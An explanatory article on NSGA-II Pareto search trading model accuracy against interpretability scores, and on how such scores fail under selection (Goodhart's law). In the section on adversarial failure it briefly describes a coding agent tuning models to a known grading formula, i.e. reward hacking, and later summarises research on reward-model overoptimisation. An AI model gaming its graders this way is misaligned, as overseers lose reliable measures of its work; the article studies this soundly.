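# Pareto search for accurate and interpretable models, and whether the interpretability score survives it

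## Pareto search with NSGA-II

Multi-objective optimisation deals with conflicting goals, which are common in machine learning. For example, a lender may want a model that predicts as accurately as possible which borrowers will fail to repay, and may also want its staff to understand how the model arrives at its predictions. The most accurate model is often too complicated for them to understand.

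So the designer of the model has to give something up, but doesn't know beforehand how much. It's probably worth losing half a percentage point of accuracy to get a model that fits on one page, but probably not ten. Which trade-offs are possible depends on which models exist, and nobody knows that without searching for them.

A Pareto search collects many models, discards any that are clearly worse than another, and lets the designer choose among the remaining compromises. Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced NSGA-II, the second version of the "non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm", in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. It is still the standard algorithm for this kind of search more than twenty years later. Liu, Virgolin and colleagues (2022) surveyed five years of work on evolving formulas under several objectives and found NSGA-II in about 70% of the papers,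 either as the main algorithm or as the baseline (*Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*).

### What an interpretability score is

A search can only compare numbers, so it needs a numerical measure of how understandable a model is. An interpretability score is a number, computed from a model or from an explanation of it, that serves as a proxy for how well a person can understand the model. The reason for using a proxy is mostly practical. A single run may go through tens of thousands of candidate models, which is too many for a panel of loan officers to review.

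Two ideas lie behind most of these scores. One is simulatability, which is whether a person can predict the model's output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) treats it as transparency of the entire model, and separates it from understanding the model's individual parts or the algorithm that trained it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts a model as simulatable if a human can reasonably take in the whole model at once and work out its output for a given input. Researchers can test this on people, but there is no agreed protocol. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the right answers, while an earlier study had people estimate a linear model's output and measured how far off they were.

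The other idea is sparsity, which means having few parts, such as input variables, rules, or terms in a formula. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, call the number of input variables a popular and often suitable proxy for a model's complexity, and therefore for its interpretability. The great advantage of sparsity is that a computer can measure it quickly, without human judgments.

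A model with fewer rules should be easier to interpret because, as *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out, a person can't work through a very large number of rules in their head, however simple each rule is. But the connection is loose, because a model can have few parts that are each hard to follow. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023) score models by three kinds of sparsity and concede that a model with low values on all three can still be complex. They claim only that such a model is much easier to interpret than one with high values, which seems right as a general tendency. That tendency may not hold for the models a search returns, however, because the search selects models for their scores rather than sampling them at random.

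### Objectives, dominance and the front

An objective is a quantity that the designer sets the search to raise or lower. Suppose the lender settles on decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about the borrower that end in "leaves", each holding a prediction. The search minimizes two objectives, error and complexity. Error is the percentage of wrong predictions for borrowers whose data wasn't used to build the tree. Complexity is the number of leaves, which is a sparsity score. Here are six trees with their scores.

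| Tree | Error (%) | Complexity (leaves) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 |
| B | 12 | 5 |
| C | 15 | 4 |
| D | 20 | 1 |
| E | 14 | 7 |
| F | 22 | 3 |

(Tree D has a single leaf, so it asks no questions and gives the same answer for everyone. If 80% of borrowers repay, a tree that always predicts "will repay" has an error of exactly 20%. Keep an eye on D.)

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates E because it has lower error and fewer leaves, and D dominates F for the same reason. Neither A nor D dominates the other, since A has half the error but D has far fewer leaves. The same is true of every other pair among A, B, C and D. These four form the Pareto front, the set of models found so far that no other dominates.

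A search can almost never find the front of all possible models, so it returns an approximation based on the models found so far. Dominance depends only on which of two numbers is lower, not on the size of the gap. A tree with an error of 9.99% and four hundred leaves would therefore join A on this front, as would any tree that is slightly better on one objective and much worse on the other.

### Why not just add the two numbers up?

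Alternatively, the search can combine the objectives into one and minimise *w* × error + leaves, where *w* is the number of extra leaves the designer would accept to remove one percentage point of error. There is then a single best tree, and any ordinary optimiser can search for it.

The designer has to fix *w* beforehand without knowing how to choose it, and the winner depends heavily on its value. A wins if *w* is above 2, B if it is between 0.5 and 2, and D, the tree with no splits, if it is below 0.5.

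No value of *w* gives C the lowest score. To beat B, it needs 15*w* + 4 < 12*w* + 5, so *w* must be below 1/3. To beat D, it needs 15*w* + 4 < 20*w* + 1, so *w* must be above 3/5, and no number meets both conditions. On a plot of error against leaves, C lies slightly behind the straight line from B to D, in a dent in the front. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) explains that a weighted sum has straight level lines, and a straight line can't touch the bottom of a dent. C is still the best tree for a lender whose form has room for at most four outcomes.

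*Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS* (Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs, 2021) adds three practical problems: the weights need tuning by hand, objectives that range over several orders of magnitude are hard to combine, and the solutions tend to cluster in a small region of the front.

Some ways of combining objectives do reach C. The Tchebycheff method takes the best value seen on each objective (here 10% error and one leaf), measures how far each model falls short of it, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the larger of the two results. With a weight of 3 on error and 5 on leaves, C scores 15, against 20 for B, 30 for D and 40 for A. Alternatively, the designer can turn one objective into a limit and ask for the lowest error with at most four leaves, which also gives C. But both methods need a number from the designer in advance and return only one model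 per run, so the designer has to run them repeatedly with different settings to see the whole range of compromises.

The weighted sum is still a good method if the lender knows what a leaf is worth. *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2020) lists its theoretical defects but uses it in one of the paper's two methods, because it is fast and tends to work well in practice. A Pareto search is useful when the designer doesn't know what a leaf is worth and wants to compare A, B, C and D before deciding.

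### One generation of NSGA-II

NSGA-II is an evolutionary algorithm. It maintains a fixed-size population of candidate models, makes new candidates by recombining and altering old ones, and then selects which to keep. Each round is called a generation. The candidates need not be complete models. With neural networks, researchers usually use evolution to choose only the structure and ordinary training to set the millions of weights, because evolutionary methods work poorly with so many numbers.

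Suppose the current population has only three members, trees A, E and F. This is far too small for a real search, but it lets us follow every step.

The algorithm first selects parents. It draws two trees at random, keeps the better one as a parent, and repeats this until it has enough. The better tree is the one on the better front or, if both are on the same front, the one in a less crowded part of it. Crowding is defined exactly below.

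Crossover then combines two parents. For tree-shaped models, this is commonly done by copying one parent and replacing a random branch with a random branch from the other. Mutation changes a single tree at random, for instance by replacing a branch with a newly generated one. The algorithm makes as many offspring as the population has members, and measures the error and number of leaves of each. Let the three offspring be B, C and D.

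Next the algorithm pools parents and offspring, which gives the six trees of the table. Pooling matters because it lets a good parent stay in the running even if all its children turn out worse. (The name for this is elitism. Critics of the original NSGA had complained about its absence.)

Non-dominated sorting divides the pool into fronts. For each tree, the algorithm counts how many others dominate it and lists those it dominates. A, B, C and D have a count of zero, so they form the first front. E has a count of one, because of B, and F has a count of one, because of D. The algorithm then sets the first front aside and lowers the counts of the trees its members dominate. E and F drop to zero and become the second front. In a larger pool, this would continue until every model had a front. Keeping these counts and lists was one of Deb and colleagues' contributions. It made sorting time grow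 with roughly the square of the population size instead of the cube.

The last step is survival. The algorithm fills the new population one front at a time for as long as whole fronts fit. Here the first front doesn't fit, because it has four trees and there are only three places. The algorithm chooses which tree to drop using the crowding distance, a measure of how isolated a model is on its front.

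To compute it, the algorithm lines the front up along each objective in turn. The models at the two ends of the line receive an infinite distance. Every model in between receives the gap between its two neighbours, divided by the full range of that objective on the front. Then the algorithm adds up the results over the objectives. On this front error ranges from 10 to 20 and complexity from 1 to 9, so the ranges are 10 and 8. B sits between A and C, and C sits between B and D:

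$$\text{B}: \frac{15-10}{10}+\frac{9-4}{8}=0.5+0.625=1.125$$

$$\text{C}: \frac{20-12}{10}+\frac{5-1}{8}=0.8+0.5=1.3$$

A and D are at the ends and get infinity. So the survivors are A, D and C, and B is out.

It's slightly odd that NSGA-II drops B. A weighted sum with *w* = 1 would have chosen it, and so would plenty of designers, since it has four fewer leaves than A and is two percentage points less accurate. NSGA-II drops it only because it has close neighbours. Crowding distance measures how isolated a tree is, regardless of how good it is. The rule keeps the front spread out so that the designer has a real range to choose from.

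With a sensible population size this does much less harm, since B would have stayed. Deb and colleagues used a population of 100 and allowed 25,000 evaluations per run. They tested NSGA-II against two rival algorithms on nine two-objective problems whose true fronts were known. It spread its solutions more evenly than both rivals on all nine and got closer to the true front on seven. Population size still matters. According to *Speeding Up the NSGA-II With a Simple Tie-Breaking Rule* (2024), existing proofs that NSGA-II finds a whole front require a population larger than the front by some constant factor, and the running time then grows roughly in proportion to the population.

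### The extremes are safe

Because their crowding distances are infinite, the model with the lowest error and the model with the best interpretability score rank first for selection in every generation. Under mild conditions, they can be proven to survive. *Speeding Up the NSGA-II via Dynamic Population Sizes* (2025) uses the infinite distances to prove this on a standard two-objective benchmark for any population of four or more.

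This is deliberate, and for most purposes it's a good idea, because the front would shrink towards the middle if the algorithm dropped its end points. But in a search for accurate and interpretable models, it guarantees a place to the model with the best interpretability score, *regardless of how accurate it is*. In the example, that model is D. Crowding distance also settles ties when the algorithm picks parents, so D will be chosen over B or C whenever it is compared with them.

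Liu and colleagues ran NSGA-II thirty times on the Airfoil data set, with a population of 500 formulas and with accuracy and size as the objectives. Within a few generations, very small formulas made up most of the population. Formulas with a single component, which is just one variable or one constant, never fell much below a third of the population, and formulas with more than twenty components hardly appeared.

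Crowding distance is only part of the explanation. Good small formulas are quick to find, so they appear early. Two identical formulas also don't dominate each other, since neither is strictly better at anything, so copies can pile up on the first front. This is harmful because small formulas are less likely to produce accurate offspring. Liu and colleagues checked this separately by collecting formulas of many sizes, repeatedly altering and recombining them, and counting how often the offspring were accurate enough to rank with the top tenth of the collection. Larger parents produced such offspring more often. They capped the number of survivors of each size to prevent the pile-up, setting each cap according to how well parents of that size had performed. The modified algorithm equalled or beat seven existing methods in almost all comparisons on ten data sets.

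Those tiny formulas were at least as simple as their scores implied. A flaw in the score itself is a greater worry, because models that benefit from it will tend to collect at the high-scoring end of the front, where NSGA-II protects models most. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people optimize for it.

Adding more objectives, for instance by scoring interpretability in several ways at once, creates a separate problem. Karl and colleagues explain that with many objectives few models dominate one another, so sorting them into fronts barely distinguishes between them. A model's neighbours on one objective are also often different from its neighbours on another, so crowding distance no longer measures how crowded the region around a model is. *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem*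 (2024) proves that on one benchmark with four or more objectives, NSGA-II misses a constant fraction of the front unless it has exponential time or a population out of proportion to the size of the front. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) shows that redefining the distance removes the difficulty on such benchmarks. These are artificial problems on strings of bits, and it's unclear how far the results carry over to real models, but error plus the three kinds of sparsity in Schneider and colleagues already makes four objectives.

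### Hypervolume, and what a useless model is worth

A Pareto search returns a set of models, so comparing two searches means comparing two sets. This is usually done with hypervolume, the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) between a front and a fixed reference point that is bad on every objective. To compute it for two objectives, one draws a rectangle from each model on the front to the reference point and measures the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) mentions that hypervolume is popular because it can be computed without knowing the true front. If one front dominates another, it also has a larger hypervolume.

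With the reference point at an error of 25 and a complexity of 10, the front A, B, C, D covers a strip of height 1 from 10 to 12 along the error axis, height 5 from 12 to 15, height 6 from 15 to 20, and height 9 from 20 to 25. The total area is 2 + 15 + 30 + 45 = 92. Without D, the last strip would have height 6 and the total would be 77. D therefore contributes 15, more than any other tree, even though the lender learns nothing from it.

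If the reference point moves to an error of 20, the error from predicting "will repay" for everybody, D's rectangle shrinks to zero width, so D contributes nothing. The table gives each tree's contribution (the area lost by removing that tree alone) for four reference points.

| Reference point (error, leaves) | Whole front | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 10) | 47 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
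| (21, 9.8) | 53.8 | 1.6 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| (25, 10) | 92 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 15 |
| (30, 17) | 277 | 16 | 12 | 5 | 30 |

The choice of reference point leaves the hypervolume contributions of B and C unchanged. It affects only the two extreme trees, whose contributions can range from zero to more than everything else on the front.

The choice of reference point can reverse a comparison between two algorithms. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) compares a set of two extreme solutions, (0,5) and (5,0), with a set of four solutions spaced evenly between them. With the reference point at (6,6), the in-between set has the larger hypervolume, 19 to 11. With the reference point at (11,11), the extreme set has the larger hypervolume, 96 to 94. There's no consensus on where the point should go. People often put it a tenth of the front's range beyond the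 worst values on the front, as in the (21, 9.8) row above. Those who care about extreme solutions can put it a full range beyond, as in the (30, 17) row. Of the 48 software-engineering studies in that review that used hypervolume, 23 didn't report how they had chosen the point.

When a search trades accuracy against interpretability, a natural reference point for accuracy is the error of a model that has learned nothing. In their search over image-recognition networks, Carmichael and colleagues set the reference accuracy at the rate of random guessing, because some networks got high interpretability scores while predicting no better than chance. Beucler, Grundner and colleagues (2024), who plot fronts of error against complexity for models of the atmosphere in *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value*, similarly warn that a model that predicts zero everywhere doesn't generally add value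 merely because it is simpler. A reported gain in hypervolume from such a search is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reference point.

Moving the reference point changes only the marks. NSGA-II doesn't use it, so D would still survive and breed. To get rid of D during the search, the designer has to impose a constraint. Under Deb and colleagues' modified rule of dominance, a model that meets the constraints dominates any model that violates them. If both models violate them, the one with the smaller violation dominates. If both comply, the ordinary rule applies. If the designer requires an error of at most 19%, D and F rank behind all the others. The first front is then A, B and C, which exactly fill the three places, so B is back and crowding distance isn't used.

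The constraint works because the lender can measure error and knows what error a worthless tree would have. But it would also admit an accurate tree with few leaves whose questions are too convoluted for any loan officer to answer. The search uses only error and the number of leaves, and both would count in that tree's favour.

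## How an interpretability score can fail when models are selected for it

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had kept a stable relationship with it. In most cases the relationship then broke down, as Thomas and Uminsky recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020). Goodhart concluded that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about university audits in 1997.

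A search can break the link between an interpretability score and what it stands for simply by keeping the models with the best scores. Goodhart's law can therefore apply to decision trees, even though they can't change their behaviour in response to a policy, as people do when a central bank changes its own. The result is usually called gaming, which here means raising the interpretability score without making the model easier to understand, whether or not anyone intended it.

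### Four ways to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose the lender scores a few dozen trees by giving loan officers a short quiz on each. The tree with the highest score is probably easy to follow, but it was probably also quizzed on officers who happened to do well, because selecting for the score selects for both. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) still treats it as the easiest of the four failures to overcome, because anyone who knows how noisy the quiz is can lower the winning score accordingly. This gives the lender a realistic expectation, but if every score gets the same discount, the same tree still wins.

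*Extremal* failure happens when selection pushes models outside the range in which the score used to work. Suppose loan officers have always found trees with fewer leaves easier to use, but every tree they have used contained only simple questions, such as whether the borrower earns more than a certain amount. A search that minimises leaves may produce a four-leaf tree in which every question is a formula in a dozen variables, and the officers' experience with ordinary trees would not apply to it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. This type of failure is harder to anticipate than noise, since the score may seem to work well until the search leaves the range where it is reliable.

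In *causal* failure, the score and the goal were correlated for a reason that the search doesn't reproduce. For example, models with few input variables may have been easy to understand because careful analysts built them, dropping redundant variables and choosing ones that meant something to the staff. A search that minimises the number of variables reproduces only the first habit. It could even merge income, debt and age into a single "index", which cuts the count by two without making the model easier to understand.

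*Adversarial* failure requires a second agent with its own goals, such as a software vendor that tunes its models to the scoring formula because its fee depends on the interpretability score. NSGA-II has no goals, so this type doesn't apply to it. A coding agent that writes models and knows how the lender will grade them is more like the vendor. It may also tune its models to the formula, which is usually called reward hacking.

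### The best of many candidates

To see how much harm noise alone does, suppose each candidate model has a true interpretability *T*, and its score *S* is *T* plus an error *E* that is independent of *T*. Let *T* and *E* each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, and the largest of 100 is 2.51. Multiplying by √2 gives the winner's expected score, which is 2.18 with 10 candidates and 3.55 with 100.

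To find out how much of this is real, we need the expected true value of a model with a given score *s*:

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S=s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version of this result. They interpret it to mean that optimisation effort is split between the real quantity and the noise in proportion to their variances. Here the variances are equal, so the real quantity accounts for half of the selected candidate's expected score. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an expected true value of 1.09, and the highest-scoring of 100 has 1.77.

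The score becomes more inflated as the number of candidates grows, but the true value still rises. A lender who could see *T* directly and took the best of 100 candidates would get 2.51. A lender who chose by the noisy score would get 71% of that, which is much better than not searching.

The score is, however, less useful for telling the selected models apart. Its correlation with true interpretability is 0.71 across all candidates but only 0.30 among the top 1% by score. Strathern's sentence is literally true of this example, since the score became a worse measure when it was made the target, but selecting on it was still a good idea.

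### Rare, large errors

That result depends on the shape of the error's distribution. A standard normal distribution is light-tailed, and an error of 6 or more occurs about once in a billion draws. Large errors are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by the same number, perhaps six, however large the error is.

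If errors in the interpretability score are light-tailed, a model with a very high score is usually interpretable and also fairly lucky, but if they are heavy-tailed, it is usually an ordinary model whose score was raised by one very large error.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out the consequences for several combinations of goal and independent error. If both are normally distributed, the goal keeps rising, as above. If the goal has a ceiling and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a heavier tail than the normal, the goal rises for a while and then levels off. Further selection then neither helps nor hurts, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law. If the goal has a ceiling and the error follows a power law, the goal rises and then falls, eventually to the average of unselected candidates. They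 call this the strong form.

When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law with exponent 3.5, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula gives the following averages for models that score above 4. The best possible models (goal 1) have an average score of 6.0, and the worst possible models (goal 0) average 6.67. A worse model needs a larger error to score above 4, and under a power law, models that need a larger error also tend to exceed 4 by more. The very highest scores therefore tend to go to the worst models.

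El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate how selective a search can safely be when the goal has a ceiling and the error follows a power law. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, it can be counterproductive to select fewer than about the top half of candidates. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits depend on the assumptions. If the goal also has a heavy tail, selection can be much stricter before it does harm (in one of their examples, about one candidate in four million), and if the error's tail is sufficiently thinner than the goal's, stricter selection never does harm.

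El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm that influences its user's tastes, with a measure that underestimates this influence. Over 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, so most people would consider the measure a good proxy. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal, but the setting with the highest measure (61,099) scored 986. They say such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about practice, but it does show that choosing the setting with the highest measure can give a bad result even when the correlation is 0.8.

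All of these theorems except one worst-case result assume that the error is independent of the goal. That is doubtful for interpretability scores, because the tricks that inflate a score may well make the model harder to read. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If the goal and the error are both normal and the goal varies more than the error, dependence changes the numbers, but the goal still rises while its correlation with the measure fades. They call this "benign". They also construct a case with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the goal is lower, and there selection drives the goal down to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the score that a model must exceed cuts the expected goal to a quarter when the tail exponent is 3, and to an eighth when it is 4.

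A similar failure can occur without power laws. Suppose 99% of candidates have a score equal to their true interpretability, which is drawn from the standard normal distribution. The other 1% use a trick that gives them a score of 5, although their true interpretability is −2. The table compares this case with the earlier example of normal errors.

| Candidates tried | Normal error: winner's score | Normal error: winner's true value | Rare trick: winner's score | Rare trick: winner's true value |
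|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.09 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.00 | −2.00 |

With the rare trick, the true value peaks at around a dozen candidates and then collapses, while the score keeps rising smoothly. If the lender had checked this score beforehand on a large random sample of candidates, its correlation with true interpretability would have been 0.79, higher than the 0.71 of the harmless score. A check on random models mostly tests the score on models unlike those the search will select.

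An evolutionary search will probably also do worse than the table suggests. The table assumes that each candidate is drawn independently, so the trick stays at one in 100 candidates. But NSGA-II always keeps the model with the best score, so a model that uses the trick can pass it on in every generation.

It is unclear whether real interpretability scores have errors like these, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how common heavy tails are in practice. Leaf counts may be vulnerable. A tree can't have fewer than one leaf, so there is a limit to how good the score can get, but there is no limit to how convoluted the questions in a four-leaf tree can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate about this situation for measures in general. They suggest that if the measure has no long tail but the goal has a long tail of terrible outcomes, the error has the same long tail as the goal.

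### What happens when people turn up the pressure

Two groups have watched the true goal while increasing the optimisation of a proxy, though neither worked on interpretability.

Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which are models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the human and supplied the "gold" score. Smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then generated *n* answers to each prompt, picked the one that a small model scored highest, and looked up its gold score. As *n* grew, the gold score rose and then fell. It fitted the formula

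$$R = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β. Since *d* grows very slowly (it is 1.2 for 10 answers, 1.9 for 100 and 3.2 for 60,000), a designer who has tested a proxy only on modest values of *n* may not yet have reached the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its predictions on up to 60,000.

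Larger proxies had a smaller β and so a gentler decline, and more training data also helped. Independent, light-tailed noise can't cause a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal failure, in which the search moves to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. An interpretability score learned from human judgments could fail in the same way.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much true reward is lost by optimising a proxy too far. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and the designer's reward is often only a proxy for the true one. They rescale the true reward so that the worst possible behaviour gets 0 and the best gets 1, then optimise the proxy increasingly hard. The "normalised drop height" is the highest true reward reached along the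 way minus the true reward at full optimisation. A drop of 0.3 means that stopping at the best point would have given a true reward higher by 30% of the whole range.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tested how the true reward changes as a proxy for it is optimised. The experiments used small artificial worlds, such as grids and random mazes of states, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of them, the true reward fell after a certain point. In the rest, maximising the proxy did no harm compared with stopping early. The paper explains this geometrically. The achievable behaviours form a solid with flat faces and corners, and full optimisation ends at a corner. A proxy that points in nearly the same direction as the true reward leads to the same corner, but beyond some critical angle it leads to a different one.

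We can infer little about decision trees from the 19.3% share, because it depends on which worlds and rewards the researchers sampled, but the same method would work for trees. The lender could save the leading trees after 10, 50 and 250 generations, test how well loan officers understand each batch, and see whether their understanding peaks before the score does. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the drop in their setting.

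### Does the accuracy objective protect the score?

A Pareto search also selects for accuracy, which might limit gaming of the interpretability score because a model that games the score must still predict well.

A model might have an error of 10% and an interpretability score of 0.4, where higher is better. A second model makes exactly the same predictions, but a mutation has rearranged its parts so that it scores 0.7 without being any easier to understand. The second model dominates the first because it has the same error and a better score. NSGA-II moves the first model to a lower front and eventually drops it, so the designer never sees it. The accuracy objective doesn't prevent this because the two models are equally accurate.

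The outcome is somewhat better if the trick reduces accuracy. If the twin's error is 12% instead, neither model dominates the other, so the honest model stays on the front. But the twin stays too, and to the designer it looks like a reasonable compromise that gives up two points of accuracy for a much more interpretable model. To remove the twin, the search would have to find a model that matches its score of 0.7 with no more than 12% error, and honest models may not be able to do that.

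The trick could also improve accuracy, which I think is the most worrying possibility for scores that count parts. Twelve-variable questions can separate good borrowers from bad ones better than simple questions, without adding leaves. When complexity helps prediction and the score counts only some kinds of complexity, the accuracy objective pushes the search towards the kinds that aren't counted. So the accuracy objective protects the score only when gaming the score lowers accuracy, and even then only partly.

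Using several interpretability scores instead of one may help. Thomas and Uminsky recommend a slate of metrics, citing a *Harvard Business Review* article which argues that several metrics are much harder to game at once than one. The article's example is a law firm that stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria. Majka and El-Mhamdi similarly suggest combining proxies to reduce the error. If the errors are normal and independent, averaging four scores cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the expected true value of the top-scoring of 100 candidates from 1.77 to 2.24.

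But the scores' errors may not be independent. A convoluted question in a model might not raise its counts of leaves, variables or interactions. In a Pareto search, if the designer enters the four scores as separate objectives, a model with the highest value on one of them can be dominated only by a model that ties it on that score. A model can therefore reach the front by excelling at only one score. Averaging the scores or setting a minimum for each avoids this, but the designer must then choose the weights or limits in advance.

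### The measured front and the true front

Selection can also distort the accuracy score. The lender rightly measures error on borrowers whose data wasn't used to build the trees. But if the search uses the same borrowers in every generation to decide which trees survive, it favors trees that happen to do well on those particular borrowers.

If the lender tests 100 trees on 400 borrowers, and every tree has a true error of 15%, chance alone moves each measured error by about 1.8 percentage points. If these chance errors were independent across trees, the lowest measured error would be about 10.5%. A front consists of models chosen for their low measured error, so it looks better on the data used for selection than it will on new borrowers.

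Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, ask how the front on the available data (the empirical front) relates to the true front, the one unlimited data would give. They assume that, with enough data, the measured value of each objective is close to its true value for all models at once. If so, a search that finds the whole empirical front will find, for every model on the true front, one that is nearly as good on every objective.

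The empirical front can contain models that are far from the true front. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so that no model can do better than 50% error, and the models are step functions judged on error and number of jumps. The true front contains only constant functions, because jumps add complexity without reducing error. On a finite sample, however, each extra jump lets the function fit a few more of the coin flips. The empirical front therefore runs from simple, inaccurate functions to complex, seemingly accurate ones, and this apparent trade-off is entirely due to overfitting.

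Súkeník and Lampert prove the reverse under an extra condition on the shape of the true front, but they don't expect most real problems to satisfy it. They apply the result to the LASSO, a standard method for fitting linear models with few variables, and advise checking its solutions on separate validation data if sparsity matters. A model on the LASSO's front may use far more variables than another with similar true accuracy.

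Wegel, Kovačević and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions*, note that there is still little formal work on how well estimated fronts match true ones. They show how much hypervolume an estimated front keeps if it falls short of the true front by at most ε on any objective. If the reference point is at *r* on every axis, and *r* is at least twice any value on the true front, then with *K* objectives the estimated front keeps at least (1 − 2ε/*r*)^*K* of the true hypervolume. When ε is 5% of *r*, that guarantees 81% with two objectives and about 66% with four.

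Testing on new data solves only part of the problem. Súkeník and Lampert say that an objective "generalises trivially" if it depends on the model alone and not on any data. Leaf count is one such objective, because a tree has the same number of leaves whichever borrowers it is applied to. A model that games the score will therefore keep that score on new data and be just as hard to understand. A team can report a Pareto front on new borrowers, with every number correct, and still have no evidence that anyone understands the models better.

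### Three questions for any such search

An interpretability score can improve without the model becoming easier to understand. For example, a decision tree can have fewer leaves because the questions at its splits are more complicated. You can usually find such changes in a few minutes by examining the scoring formula.

Whether the search finds a model that scores well without being interpretable depends on which models it can build and how many it tries. If the lender's software allows only questions about a single variable, such as "is income above 30,000?", the search can't produce the twelve-variable formula, however many models it tries. The same score can therefore be reliable in one search and useless in another. It is often easier to restrict the models the search can build than to fix the score.

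*Was there an independent check?* An independent check is a test of understanding that the search didn't optimise and that isn't computed from the same quantities as the score. If the score is a tree's leaf count, counting its questions is not an independent check, because a tree of yes-or-no questions always has exactly one more leaf than questions. Asking loan officers to predict the tree's output for new borrowers would be one, provided that the trees come from the final front and their scores differ widely.

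## Fuzzy rule systems scored by counting rules

Pareto search for interpretable models began with fuzzy rule systems, which are sets of if-then rules that use words such as "high" and "low" instead of exact thresholds. Hisao Ishibuchi and colleagues were searching for fronts of such systems in 1995, seven years before NSGA-II appeared. They scored interpretability by the number of rules.

### What a fuzzy rule is

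Suppose a greenhouse controls its fan with two rules:

- If the temperature is high, turn the fan on.
- If the temperature is medium, turn the fan off.

An ordinary rule defines "high" by a cut-off, such as 25 °C. A fuzzy rule uses a membership function, which gives every temperature a degree between 0 and 1. "High" might have degree 0 up to 20 °C, then rise steadily to 1 at 30 °C. "Medium" might have degree 1 at 20 °C and fall to 0 at 10 °C and 30 °C. A temperature of 27 °C is then high to degree 0.7 and medium to degree 0.3, so the first rule applies and the fan goes on.

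If a rule has several conditions, the system usually multiplies their degrees. Many systems also multiply the result by a weight for that rule, then follow the rule with the highest product. Systems that predict a number usually average the outputs of all the rules, with the best-fitting rules counting most.

### Accuracy against the number of rules

Ishibuchi, Murata and Turksen (1995), in *Selecting Linguistic Classification Rules by Two-Objective Genetic Algorithms*, worked with the well-known iris data, which gives four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. They described each measurement with five overlapping words, from "small" to "large", and added "don't care" for measurements that a rule ignores. Six options for each of four measurements make 6⁴ = 1,296 possible rules. The search looked for subsets of these rules that classified many flowers correctly with few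 rules. It ranked parents by a weighted sum, but drew new random weights for every pair, and it kept a separate store of non-dominated rule sets, some of which it put back into each generation. It found this front:

| Rules | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers classified correctly (of 150) | 0 | 50 | 99 | 141 | 144 | 145 | 146 |

The empty rule set is on the front because no rule set can have fewer than zero rules. Each of the first three rules adds at least 42 flowers, and later rules add three at most. This is because there are three species, and a species without a rule loses all 50 of its flowers. These are the three rules:

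- If sepal length is medium small and petal width is small, the flower is species 1.
- If petal length is medium, it is species 2.
- If petal width is medium large, it is species 3.

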